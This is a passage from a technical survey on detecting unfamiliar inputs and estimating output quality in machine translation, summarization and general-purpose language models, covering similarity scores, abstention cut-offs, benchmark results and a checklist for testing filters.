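Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, compared ten scores computed from models' internals across 12 translation directions. They scored target words, so a user who knows only the source language would still need an alignment to find the matching source words. The table gives average precision, which summarizes across all thresholds the share of marked words that are real errors.

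| Score | Wikipedia texts | Social media and biomedical texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| BLOOD | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Output probability | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Variation under dropout | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Best supervised model | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Average human editor | not measured | 0.28 |

The best unsupervised score comes from running the model ten times with random units switched off and measuring how much the probability of each output word varies. BLOOD, a method for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, did no better than chance. It measures how smoothly the model transforms its states from one layer to the next. Because it doesn't measure how far those states are from the training data, this result doesn't show how well a distance score would do.

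The human row shows how closely each editor's corrections match those of five others. The agreement is low because editors often differ on which words need changing. These differences also limit how well any score can appear to do when the test has only one set of annotations.

### What users do with marked source words

Zouhar and colleagues asked 52 English speakers to write requests for web forms and have them translated into Czech or Estonian. For some requests, the system marked English words in red, using a classifier based mainly on output probabilities and an external alignment. When these marks were the only help, users' average confidence in their translations fell from 3.61 to 2.84 on a five-point scale. Translation quality hardly changed, from 4.17 without the marks to 4.13 with them.

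Zouhar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the classifier, whose F1 score for detecting errors was between 0.14 and 0.37, depending on the translation system. Rephrasing can also make a translation worse. When one user changed "has expired" to "is out of date", the Czech translation became ungrammatical and old-fashioned.

Sible and Chiang's web application suggests replacements for the words it marks by searching for words with similar encoder states. In one example, the model translated "blooming" with a German verb where a noun was needed, and the application suggested "blossoming" and "flowering", among others. Sible and Chiang did not test whether the application helps users get better translations.

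### Tracing an article's score to its sentences

For long inputs, it may be enough to know which sentences are unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues compute the similarity score of an article with and without each sentence, and assign the difference to that sentence:

$$s_k = \mathrm{score}(x) - \mathrm{score}(x \text{ without sentence } k)$$

A positive value means the sentence makes the article less familiar. In one example, a news article scraped from the web contained tweets with emojis. The tweets received positive values and the main text negative ones, so a developer could see that the tweets were the problem. The method needs one extra encoder run per sentence.

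The article's score uses an average over all its tokens, so unusual sentences can cancel each other out. Suppose each state is a single number, and the training data has mean 0 and variance 1. An article has three equally long sentences with average states of 0, 0 and 6, so its average is 2 and its squared distance is 4. Removing the third sentence lowers the distance to 0, so that sentence gets a value of +4. Removing either of the others raises the distance to 9, so they get −5 each. But if the sentence averages are 0, 6 and −6, the article's distance is 0. The two unusual sentences then get −9 each and the ordinary one gets 0, so the method ranks the ordinary sentence as the least familiar.

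## Setting a threshold and checking what it withholds

The scores described so far rank inputs or outputs, but a running system also needs a cut-off for withholding them or sending them to a reviewer. The operator usually has to choose this cut-off without knowing which outputs are wrong.

### A review budget or a quantile

The simplest rule is to review a fixed share of the output. If editors have time to check 100 of the day's 1,000 translations, they check the 100 with the lowest confidence. Niehues and Pham assume this rule when they report the errors found by reviewing 10% and 20% of the output. A live system can't rank translations it hasn't produced yet, so it would use the confidence cut-off that would have selected 10% of last week's.

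Another rule sets the threshold at a quantile of the scores of held-out in-domain texts. To accept 95% of familiar inputs, an operator with 10,000 held-out sentences sorts them by distance and puts the cut-off at the 9,500th smallest distance. This rule needs no unfamiliar examples or quality ratings.

The held-out texts must not come from the data used to fit the similarity measure. In a nearest-neighbour search, for example, every stored training sentence has a distance of zero to itself, so a cut-off based on training sentences would reject almost everything new. There must also be enough held-out texts. With 100 sentences, a cut-off meant to reject 5% of familiar inputs may reject anywhere from about 2% to 11%. With 10,000, the range narrows to 4.6% to 5.4%.

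The two rules behave differently when the inputs change. If a system trained on TED talks starts receiving only wiring manuals, a budget still selects 100 translations a day, but a quantile cut-off may reject nearly all of them. The budget suits a team with fixed working hours, and the quantile cut-off suits a system that withholds output automatically.

### Pseudo-labels

Niehues and Pham also try to find the cut-off that best separates faulty from correct translations, without using human labels. They translate each sentence once with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and once with beam search, which keeps eight partial translations and returns the most probable complete one. If the two results differ, the sentence gets the pseudo-label "wrong". They choose the cut-off with the highest F-score against these pseudo-labels.

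Five invented sentences show how this can go wrong for a distance score:

| Distance | Beam and greedy results | Pseudo-label | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Right | Correct |
| 2 | Different | Wrong | Correct |
| 3 | Different | Wrong | Correct |
| 4 | Same | Right | Faulty |
| 5 | Different | Wrong | Faulty |

The ideal cut-off flags the last two sentences and has an F-score of 100 against the real faults. But the cut-off chosen using the pseudo-labels flags the last four, which gives an F-score of 86 against the pseudo-labels and only 67 against the real faults. The model may have given similar probabilities to two good words, such as "small" and "little", in the second and third sentences, and may have been confident but wrong in the fourth.

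The table shows the F-scores for the 1,177 annotated TED sentences.

| Score | Best possible cut-off | Cut-off from pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 64.66 | 63.96 |
| Encoder autoencoder | 61.94 | 61.37 |
| Decoder autoencoder | 63.96 | 61.43 |
| Encoder autoencoder with probability | 64.48 | 64.15 |
| Decoder autoencoder with probability | 65.92 | 65.54 |

These numbers look closer to each other than they are, because a system that flags every sentence already does fairly well. It finds all the faulty sentences, and 39.93% of the sentences it flags are faulty, so its F-score is

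$$F = \frac{2 \times 0.3993 \times 1}{0.3993 + 1} = 0.571$$

or 57.1 on the scale of the table. Measured from there, the combined decoder score keeps 8.5 of its 8.9 points when pseudo-labels set the cut-off. The decoder autoencoder alone keeps only 4.4 of 6.9.

Pseudo-labels probably suit the combined score better because both depend on output probabilities. The two searches tend to disagree when the model spreads its probability over several words, which is only weak evidence of distance from the training data. The encoder autoencoder loses only 0.57 points on sentences, but its F-score on source words drops from 23.54 to 16.31. With the learned alignment, the decoder autoencoder drops from 26.23 to 21.65 on words, while the combined score drops only from 27.21 to 27.02.

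The cut-off with the best F-score can also require reviewing many sentences. When 20% of sentences are reviewed, the combined decoder score finds 160 of the 470 faulty ones, for an F-score of 45.4. To reach 65.92, it would have to flag at least 343 of the 1,177 sentences, even if every additional one were faulty. If 60% of the flagged sentences were faulty, it would have to flag 573, nearly half. A team that can't check that many should instead set the cut-off by how many it can check.

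### What a 95% cut-off does to 1,000 inputs

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a quantile cut-off, but papers differ on which texts count as positives. Hofmann and colleagues count in-domain texts as positives, so their false positive rate is the share of out-of-distribution texts that pass the cut-off. Ren and colleagues count out-of-distribution texts as positives, so a false positive is an in-domain text wrongly flagged as out-of-distribution. The choice doesn't affect AUROC.

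Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. A cut-off that accepts 95% of the 900 familiar inputs rejects 45 of them. The table also includes results for AP-OOD, the method that learns which tokens to emphasize. Its average FPR95 was 70.37% for translation and 4.67% for summarization.

| System | Familiar inputs rejected | Unfamiliar inputs rejected | Unfamiliar inputs accepted | Unfamiliar share of accepted inputs |
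|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Translation with AP-OOD | 45 | 30 | 70 | 7.6% |
| Summarization with AP-OOD | 45 | 95 | 5 | 0.6% |

The translation filter, which uses decoder states, rejects more familiar inputs than unfamiliar ones and lets most of the unfamiliar ones through. With encoder states, it would reject about 25 unfamiliar inputs instead of 30. The summarization filter rejects almost all unfamiliar inputs while rejecting only as many familiar ones as the translation filter does. It also runs before generation, because it uses encoder states.

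These averages combine sources with very different rejection rates. The translation filter would reject 74 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs if all of them were IT texts, but only 6 if all were news from 2014, hardly more than the 5 expected from random rejection. Hofmann and colleagues caution that results on a few datasets may not carry over to the many untested kinds of unfamiliar input.

The proportion of unfamiliar inputs matters too. If only 10 of the 1,000 inputs were unfamiliar, even the summarization filter would reject about 50 familiar inputs while catching 9 or 10 unfamiliar ones. About five in six rejected inputs would be familiar.

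### Quality against abstention

These counts don't show whether the rejected outputs were bad. To measure that, Ren and colleagues remove the outputs with the worst scores and plot the average quality of the rest against the abstention rate (the share of outputs removed).

For example, five articles might have distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the training data, and their summaries might have quality scores of 80, 50, 70, 60 and 20, respectively. The table compares removing the most distant articles first with removing the worst summaries first.

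| Abstention rate | Average quality, most distant removed first | Average quality, worst removed first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56 | 56 |
| 20% | 65 | 65 |
| 40% | 66.7 | 70 |
| 60% | 65 | 75 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 |

Removing summaries at random would leave the expected average at 56. Ranking by distance removes the right summary first, but going from 40% to 60% abstention lowers the average because the third article has a better summary than the second. An operator who needs an average quality of 65 can see from the curve that withholding 20% of the summaries is enough.

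In Ren and colleagues' summarization test, similarity did better than perplexity at almost every abstention rate, and combining the two did best. The combined score removed summaries of Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and removed none from the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail until it had withheld about 30% of all the summaries. Half of the test articles were Reddit stories or dialogues, so there were many poor summaries to remove. On BBC articles alone, where similarity hardly correlates with quality, using it to withhold summaries would barely raise the average quality of the rest.

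In translation, similarity beat perplexity only at abstention rates above 65%, and few services could withhold that many translations. Over the whole curve, perplexity did slightly better, with an area of 0.627 compared with 0.623 for similarity. Combining the two scores raised the area to 0.647.

At low abstention rates, similarity removes the farthest texts, but perplexity does better there. This runs against Ren and colleagues' interpretation of the crossing, which is that similarity is better at rejecting far texts and perplexity at rejecting near ones. Similarity seems more useful for finding the safest third of the translations than the worst ones. The legal texts may explain part of this, because they are very close to the training data and the model translates them very well.

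### Well-translated texts from other sources

Every detector that Ren and colleagues tried fails on the legal texts. The relative distance has an AUROC of 0.389 on encoder states and 0.355 on decoder states, and logistic regression reaches only 0.485 and 0.507. With single sentences from web pages as the background, the AUROC of the relative distance falls to 0.269 and 0.259.

A system meant to show good translations should accept these texts. The table compares the AUROC of the relative distance on encoder states with translation quality for all ten sources. The held-out sentences have an AUROC of 0.5 by definition.

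| Text | AUROC | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.389 | 0.781 | 53.8 |
| News from 2014 | 0.798 | 0.731 | 39.8 |
| Held-out sentences | 0.5 | 0.674 | 41.8 |
| News discussions, test set | 0.863 | 0.671 | 37.9 |
| News discussions, development set | 0.866 | 0.664 | 30.9 |
| Medical | 0.840 | 0.643 | 34.2 |
| IT | 0.959 | 0.588 | 28.3 |
| Reddit comments | 0.943 | 0.565 | 32.0 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.552 | 22.8 |
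| Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 | 12.9 |

A perfect detector would reject all the legal texts and, with them, the best translations in the experiment. The legal texts share vocabulary with the training data, and also longer phrases. Their overlap is 7.7% when sequences of up to four words are included, compared with 8.3% for the held-out sentences and at most 5.1% for any other source.

The detector separates the 2014 news fairly well from the held-out sentences, but the model translates the news better than those sentences according to BLEURT and only slightly worse according to BLEU. A strict cut-off would therefore withhold many good translations.

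Across the ten sources, however, unfamiliarity predicts quality well. In 39 of the 45 pairs of sources, the more familiar source has the higher BLEURT score (Kendall's tau = 0.73). Similarity can therefore help decide which kinds of text a system should accept, although it is much less reliable for single sentences.

### Filters that discard good translations

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, directly measured how filtering affects translation quality. They used small models that each translate one language pair, and set every cut-off to remove about 20% of familiar sentences. They chose this strict level partly because even carefully assembled datasets can contain many outliers.

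The experiments cover two kinds of unfamiliar input. In a domain shift, the text comes from another field, such as medicine or parliamentary debate. In a language shift, the model receives a closely related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish.

RAINPROOF, the method they propose, uses the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead of hidden states. One version averages these probabilities over the output and finds the most similar average among stored outputs for training sentences. It is thus another form of training-test similarity. One of the distances it can use is the Fisher–Rao distance:

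$$\mathrm{FR}(p,q) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the probabilities that the two distributions give to vocabulary item i. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. With a vocabulary of three words, the distance between (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) is 0.33. The other version needs no training data, because it compares the probabilities at each step with a uniform distribution.

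The table shows the share of unfamiliar inputs that each filter removed and the BLEU score of the translations it kept, for familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. Both versions of RAINPROOF use the Fisher–Rao distance.

| Filter | Domain shift: removed (%) | Domain shift: BLEU | Language shift: removed (%) | Language shift: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46.2 | 0 | 50.1 |
| Perplexity | 24.2 | 50.9 | 64.6 | 59.7 |
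| Mahalanobis distance | 62.7 | 45.4 | 60.1 | 55.3 |
| RAINPROOF, stored training outputs | 63.0 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 55.6 |
| RAINPROOF, no training data | 23.0 | 50.0 | 69.3 | 59.7 |

Under domain shift, filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed more than twice as many unfamiliar inputs as filtering by perplexity, but it did not improve translation quality. Before filtering, the model scored 43.3 BLEU on the unfamiliar texts and 46.9 on the familiar ones, so removing unfamiliar texts could not raise the overall score much. The distance also did not distinguish bad translations from good ones within each group, and the groups' scores barely changed after filtering, to 43.1 and 46.7.

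The drop in the overall score from 46.2 to 45.4 is puzzling, because familiar texts score higher and make up a larger share of what the filter kept. The drop may come from averaging over several test sets. The filter withheld 36.5% of all translations without any benefit.

The version of RAINPROOF that compares against stored training outputs is a clearer example of a filter discarding the wrong translations. Under domain shift, it removed 63% of the unfamiliar inputs, and BLEU fell from 43.3 for all their translations to 37.4 for those that remained. If BLEU averaged like sentence scores, the discarded translations would have scored about 47. The version that needs no training data did much better, but it measures the shape of the output probabilities, not similarity to the training data.

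Filtering by distance worked under language shift because the unfamiliar translations were bad, with a BLEU score of 18.3 compared with 60.5 for the familiar ones. A Spanish–English model copied one Catalan sentence unchanged. It turned another, "Austràlia no és Àustria.", into "Austràlia is not Austria.", which a reader can still understand.

Perplexity beat the Mahalanobis distance under both kinds of shift. However, Darrin and colleagues also fine-tuned the translation model on development data for the perplexity filter, which may have given perplexity an advantage. On unfamiliar inputs, perplexity's relation to quality reversed when quality was measured with BERTScore, but not with BLEU or COMET.

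Li and colleagues argue that neither a large distance nor high uncertainty proves that an input is out of distribution. They conclude that combining the two measures, using a larger model or more training data, or adding unfamiliar examples to the training does not solve the problem.

Their criticism concerns detection, whereas selective generation only requires telling good outputs from bad ones. A score that fails as a detector may therefore still be useful, as with the legal texts. But predicting quality well doesn't guarantee good detection, so an operator who must refuse certain kinds of text, for legal reasons for example, can't rely on a combined score just because it predicts quality well.

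### Comparing a translation with good translations

Comparing new outputs with good outputs instead of with the training data can make the score reflect quality more closely. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) do this in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* to find hallucinations, which are translations whose content is detached from the source.

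Their method uses the decoder's attention, the weights that determine how much each source token contributes as the decoder writes each output token. Averaging these weights over all the output tokens gives every source token a share of the total. In many hallucinations, a few irrelevant tokens, such as the full stop, receive most of the attention. The simplest score measures how far the shares are from an even split:

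$$s = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\pi_i - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

where π<sub>i</sub> is the share of source token i and n is the number of source tokens. Suppose the five tokens of "Das Haus ist klein." have shares of 0.20, 0.25, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.15. The score is then 0.1. If the full stop has a share of 0.8 and the other tokens 0.05 each, it is 0.6.

The second score compares the shares with those from real translations:

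1. Translate a large held-out set and keep the attention shares of the 250,000 translations with the highest COMET scores.
2. For a new translation, take up to 1,000 of these whose length is within 10% of its own.
3. Measure the Wasserstein distance to each of them, which is the effort needed to turn one set of shares into the other.
4. Average the four smallest distances.

A combined version uses the first score if it is above the 99.9th percentile of its values for the good translations, and the second score otherwise. Guerreiro and colleagues tested all three on 3,415 German–English translations that people had checked for hallucinations. The table gives the AUROC for all hallucinations together and for three types of hallucination. Fully detached translations are unrelated to the source, strongly detached ones are mostly unrelated to it, and repetitive ones wrongly repeat words or phrases.

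| Score | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.834 | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| Attention, even split | 0.804 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.698 |
| Attention, good translations | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.776 | 0.878 |
| Attention, combined | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.930 |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.897 | 0.846 |

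Comparing with good translations helps most in detecting repetitive output, which output probability often misses. Output probability is slightly better than the combined attention score at detecting strongly detached translations. LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of the source and the translation, is best overall, but the operator has to run it in addition to the translation model.

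Like Dinh and colleagues' results with the Europarl datastore, this experiment suggests that choosing good outputs as the reference can make a similarity score more useful. It doesn't show that distances between hidden states would detect hallucinations as well as attention does, since attention directly reflects how the decoder uses the source.

Even the best of these scores gives many false alarms when its threshold is set to catch 90% of hallucinations. The combined attention score then also flags 47.56% of the other translations, and LaBSE flags 26.91%. If 10 of 1,000 translations were hallucinations, an operator would catch 9 of them but would also check about 471 other translations with the attention score, or 266 with LaBSE.

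Guerreiro and colleagues also tried a cut-off at the 99th percentile of scores from 100,000 clean held-out examples, which flags about 1% of ordinary translations. It caught most of the fully detached translations. Many strongly detached ones scored similarly to ordinary translations, and most of the repetitive ones it missed had only mild repetition.

### Checking a filter before using it

These experiments suggest a short test on one's own system:

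1. Run the filter for a while without withholding anything, and record what it would have rejected. Otherwise there are no outputs to judge for the rejected inputs.
2. For each kind of text, rate about 100 outputs that the filter would reject and 100 that it would accept. A random sample of 100 would contain only about five rejected ones at a 5% rejection rate. If the rejected outputs are no worse than the accepted ones, the filter does not help with that kind of text. With groups of this size, a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of faulty outputs could still be chance, but a difference of 20 points probably isn't.
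3. Repeat the comparison with perplexity, setting its cut-off to reject the same share of outputs. The similarity score is worth its cost only if it finds worse outputs than perplexity does, or if the two together do better than perplexity alone.
4. After retraining the model, refit the similarity measure and set a new cut-off on held-out texts. Retraining changes the hidden states, so the old autoencoder, Gaussian or stored vectors no longer match them. Then rate a new sample, because the retrained model may also make different mistakes.

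## Applying the signal to general-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model such as Llama or Gemma can translate, summarize or answer questions, depending on its prompt. Most such models have no separate encoder. A single stack of layers processes the prompt and then generates the answer, so the hidden states of the prompt tokens serve as the encoder states and those of the answer tokens as the decoder states. It is harder to decide what to measure distance from in these models, though computing the distance is as easy as before.

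Developers train general-purpose language models on vast collections of text that they often don't publish, which makes it hard to measure how similar an input is to the training data. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that access to the data would not make similarity a reliable signal, because a model may do badly at some tasks even on its own training data.

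General-purpose language models are trained on such broad data that few inputs are clearly unlike what they were trained on. The Spanish–English translation model was not trained on Catalan, but a general-purpose model's training data probably includes a good deal of it. A general-purpose model's mistakes are often false answers to ordinary questions. For example, a question about a minor poet's birthplace resembles thousands of other biographical questions, and a false answer to it resembles thousands of true ones.

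### Choosing a reference set

Without the original training data, a developer can compare new inputs or answers with one of three substitutes.

| Reference set | What a small distance suggests | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | The text resembles the material from the last stage of training | A fine-tuned model and its fine-tuning data |
| Examples of the task | The text is typical of the task | A sample of prompts, and the model's answers if the score uses answer states |
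| Correct answers | The answer resembles earlier correct answers | Prompts, the model's answers and a way to judge them |

Similarity to the fine-tuning data is a suitable signal for a model that a developer has adapted to one task, like the BBC summarizer. However, these data don't cover what the model learned before fine-tuning. The TED datastore had the same weakness for DeltaLM.

Examples of the task are easy to collect, but a question's similarity to them shows only that the question is typical of the task, which is weak evidence that the model knows the answer.

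Fitting the Gaussian only to correct answers makes the score measure distance from correct answers rather than from all answers. Suppose each hidden state is a single number. The tokens of three correct answers have states of −1, 0 and 1, and those of three wrong answers have states of 3, 4 and 5. A Gaussian fitted to all six has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4.67, so new answers with states of 1 and 3 both get a squared distance of 0.21. A Gaussian fitted only to the correct answers has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.67, so the squared distances become 1.5 and 13.5.

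The resulting score measures similarity to correct answers instead of training data. It can detect errors whose hidden states differ from those of correct answers, even if the model makes those errors often. But it no longer shows whether the training data contained enough similar examples, and it may give low scores to unusual correct answers.

### How density scores rank in benchmarks

Density scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and robust density estimation, measure how far a hidden state or an average of hidden states lies from a fitted distribution. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that, in the LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, these scores did substantially worse than simple baselines at choosing which outputs to withhold.

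Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 scores on three chat models and four tasks:

- staying faithful to a supplied text;
- answering short factual questions;
- writing long factual answers;
- refusing to describe things that don't exist.

This gives 12 combinations of model and task. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12, and robust density estimation was among them in 7. If the rankings were random, a given score would be among the five worst in only one or two combinations. The models date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters, because human error labels were available only for answers from those models.

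Which score performed best varied much more than which ones performed worst. Kendall's tau between the rankings of the scores was only 0.09 to 0.13 across tasks with the same model, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 across models on the same task. A benchmark on one task is therefore a poor guide to choosing a score for another.

The number of tokens in the answer is a useful baseline. On the faithfulness task with Llama 2 13B, it had an AUROC of 0.75, which here is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one. None of the 46 scores did better. The share of answers with unsupported content rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Among answers of similar length, the token count was barely better than chance, so a score can look useful on the whole test set only because it increases with length.

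Density scores do better in some settings. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tests models that locate items on a screen, and ranks density methods and trained classifiers among the most stable scores for open-weight models. In five combinations of model and dataset, AUROCs were 0.386 to 0.506 for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 0.681 to 0.859 for the relative distance. The relative distance here starts from separate class means, whereas Ren and colleagues used a single mean for text, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

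### A distance for every token and layer

Most density scores for language models average the token states of one layer before measuring the distance. Vazhentsev and colleagues measure each token first, at every layer, and compare it with tokens from good answers:

1. Have the model answer a set of training prompts, and rate each answer.
2. Keep the tokens of the good answers. For five of the question-answering datasets, an answer had to match the reference exactly. For the other datasets, it needed a score above 0.3 from AlignScore, a model that rates how well one text supports another.
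3. For each layer l, compute the mean μ<sub>l</sub> and covariance Σ<sub>l</sub> of these tokens' states.
4. For a new answer, compute the Mahalanobis distance of each token at each layer, and average over the tokens.

For an answer y with N tokens, the score at layer l is

$$U_l(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_l(t_i)-\mu_l\big)^T\,\Sigma_l^{-1}\,\big(h_l(t_i)-\mu_l\big)$$

where h<sub>l</sub>(t<sub>i</sub>) is the state of token i. The relative version subtracts the distance to tokens that the model generates for a background set of prompts.

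Measuring tokens individually improved the results on every dataset except SamSum, a collection of chat dialogues with summaries. Averages over the whole answer did about as well as random selection or worse, except on school math problems. The middle layers usually gave the best token distances, whereas Ren and colleagues had used the top layer of their encoder–decoder models.

Choosing good answers also helped, raising the result by 0.2 to 0.3 over using all the answers on medical questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A lower cut-off lets in wrong answers and a higher one discards right ones, but the exact value made little difference except on the medical questions, where 0.3 was clearly better than the other values tried.

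### Combining the layers

The best layer varies between tasks, so Vazhentsev and colleagues train a linear regression to combine the layers. They fit the Gaussians on one part of the rated answers and train the regression on the rest. Using the same answers for both would make the distances too small, since the Gaussians would already be fitted to those answers.

Distances at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, which makes regression coefficients unstable. The method therefore first reduces the list of layer distances to ten principal components, c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>10</sub>. With the output probability P as an additional input, the predicted uncertainty is

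$$\hat u = a + \sum_{k=1}^{10} b_k c_k + b_{11} P$$

The regression learns the coefficients a and b from the quality ratings. It can give some layers a negative weight, so an answer farther from the reference set at those layers counts as more reliable. The final score is a learned prediction based on distances, so it doesn't have to rise with distance.

### Results on eleven datasets

The experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Vazhentsev and colleagues evaluated the scores with the prediction–rejection ratio, the same measure as in the LM-Polygraph benchmark:

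$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each A is the area under the curve of average quality against abstention rate. In the earlier example of five articles with distances 1 to 5, withholding the most distant first gives a ratio of about 0.80 when calculated from the five listed points. A ratio of 0 means the withholding order is no better than random, and a negative ratio means it is worse.

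The table gives the results for Llama. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on hidden states to predict whether an answer is true. The distances are relative, and a regression combines them. Quality is accuracy for the last two datasets and AlignScore for the others.

| Dataset | Output probability | SAPLMA | Distances | Distances and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BBC summaries | −0.128 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
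| SamSum, dialogue summaries | 0.218 | 0.313 | 0.282 | 0.408 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 0.096 | 0.179 | −0.004 | 0.016 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical research | −0.011 | 0.155 | 0.213 | 0.202 |
| MedQUAD, medical questions | 0.356 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| CoQA, reading comprehension | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| SciQ, science questions | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
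| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| GSM8k, school mathematics | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

The distances alone beat output probability on 6 of the 11 datasets, and adding the probability raises this to 8. Probability is much better than distance on trivia, where the answers are short. None of the distance scores helps with the CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

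The largest gain, on MMLU, did not occur with Gemma, for which output probability alone had a ratio of 0.784 and the combined score had 0.769. But across all the datasets, the combined score had the best average rank for both models.

The method also works on individual claims in long answers. With Mistral 7B, the distances had an AUROC of 0.647 for finding false claims, compared with 0.620 for the probability of the claim. Claim-conditioned probability, which accounts for whether the model's alternative tokens would change the meaning of a claim, reached 0.716. Combining it with the distances raised the AUROC to 0.750.

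For most datasets, 200 to 500 rated answers gave results only slightly below those with 2,000 to 5,000. The combined scores added 5% to 8% to the running time, while methods that compare several sampled answers added 315% to 700%.

### Transfer to other tasks

A developer may have no rated answers for a new task. To simulate this, Vazhentsev and colleagues left out one dataset, trained the scores on 400 examples from each of the others, and tested them on the one left out.

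They also tested HUQ, the combined ranking from the LM-Polygraph benchmark, with the learned distance score instead of the plain Mahalanobis distance. If the distance score is below a threshold, HUQ ranks the answer by probability alone. Otherwise it uses a weighted sum of the answer's probability and distance ranks.

| Dataset | Output probability | Regression trained on the same task | Regression trained on other tasks | HUQ trained on other tasks |
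|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.770 |

The regression loses accuracy on four of the five datasets when its training examples come from other tasks, and on two of them it performs worse than output probability. HUQ has the best average rank, but it performs almost the same as probability alone on SamSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, so its advantage comes from SciQ and MMLU. SAPLMA transfers much worse, with ratios between −0.097 and 0.129 on these datasets.

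Vazhentsev and colleagues see HUQ's result on MMLU as evidence that the method can generalize broadly, since none of the other datasets is multiple choice. But they tested transfer only with Llama, whose output probability was an unusually weak confidence signal on MMLU, so the gain may not hold for Gemma.

### Distance to the questions used for training confidence

A study of learned confidence suggests one reason such scores transfer poorly. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. A linear layer reads the prediction from the model's hidden states, so the model doesn't state it in words.

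The accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Yax and colleagues compare it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities p over the M options. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy is 0.01. A useful confidence score should be low for this question, but consistency is high.

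The questions came from science, medicine and arithmetic. The science and arithmetic questions came in both four-option and ten-option versions, which gave five datasets. Training and test questions always covered different topics. For example, the test questions covered ophthalmology when the training questions covered other medical fields.

The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. On the medical questions, however, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test set contained easy multiplications, which closely resemble the additions, subtractions and harder multiplications in the training set.

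For each of the five training sets, Yax and colleagues then measured the average distance from each of the 38,581 test questions to the 100 nearest training questions, using vectors from a separate embedding model. Learned confidence was closer to accuracy for test questions near the training questions, and closer to consistency for those farther away. The correlation between distance and this shift was 0.49.

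This correlation pools very different datasets. About 62% of the test questions are arithmetic, and many questions appear twice, once with four answer options and once with ten. Arithmetic questions are close to the arithmetic training sets and far from the others, so part of the correlation may reflect the type of question. However, Yax and colleagues report the same trend for every training set.

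Here "training data" means the questions used to train a confidence score, not the language model's original training corpus. Developers have these questions, so they can use a new question's distance from them to judge when to trust the score. The score may detect the model's confident errors on questions close to the training questions, but on more distant ones it mostly duplicates the information in the model's answer probabilities.

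### What hidden states add to the output

A hidden-state score can detect errors well and still add little if the text and its probabilities already reveal the same errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much information hidden states add to a baseline that makes full use of the output. The baseline combined the answer, its form and length, the full text, token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and the prompt. They then added a classifier trained on hidden states, which is not a distance score.

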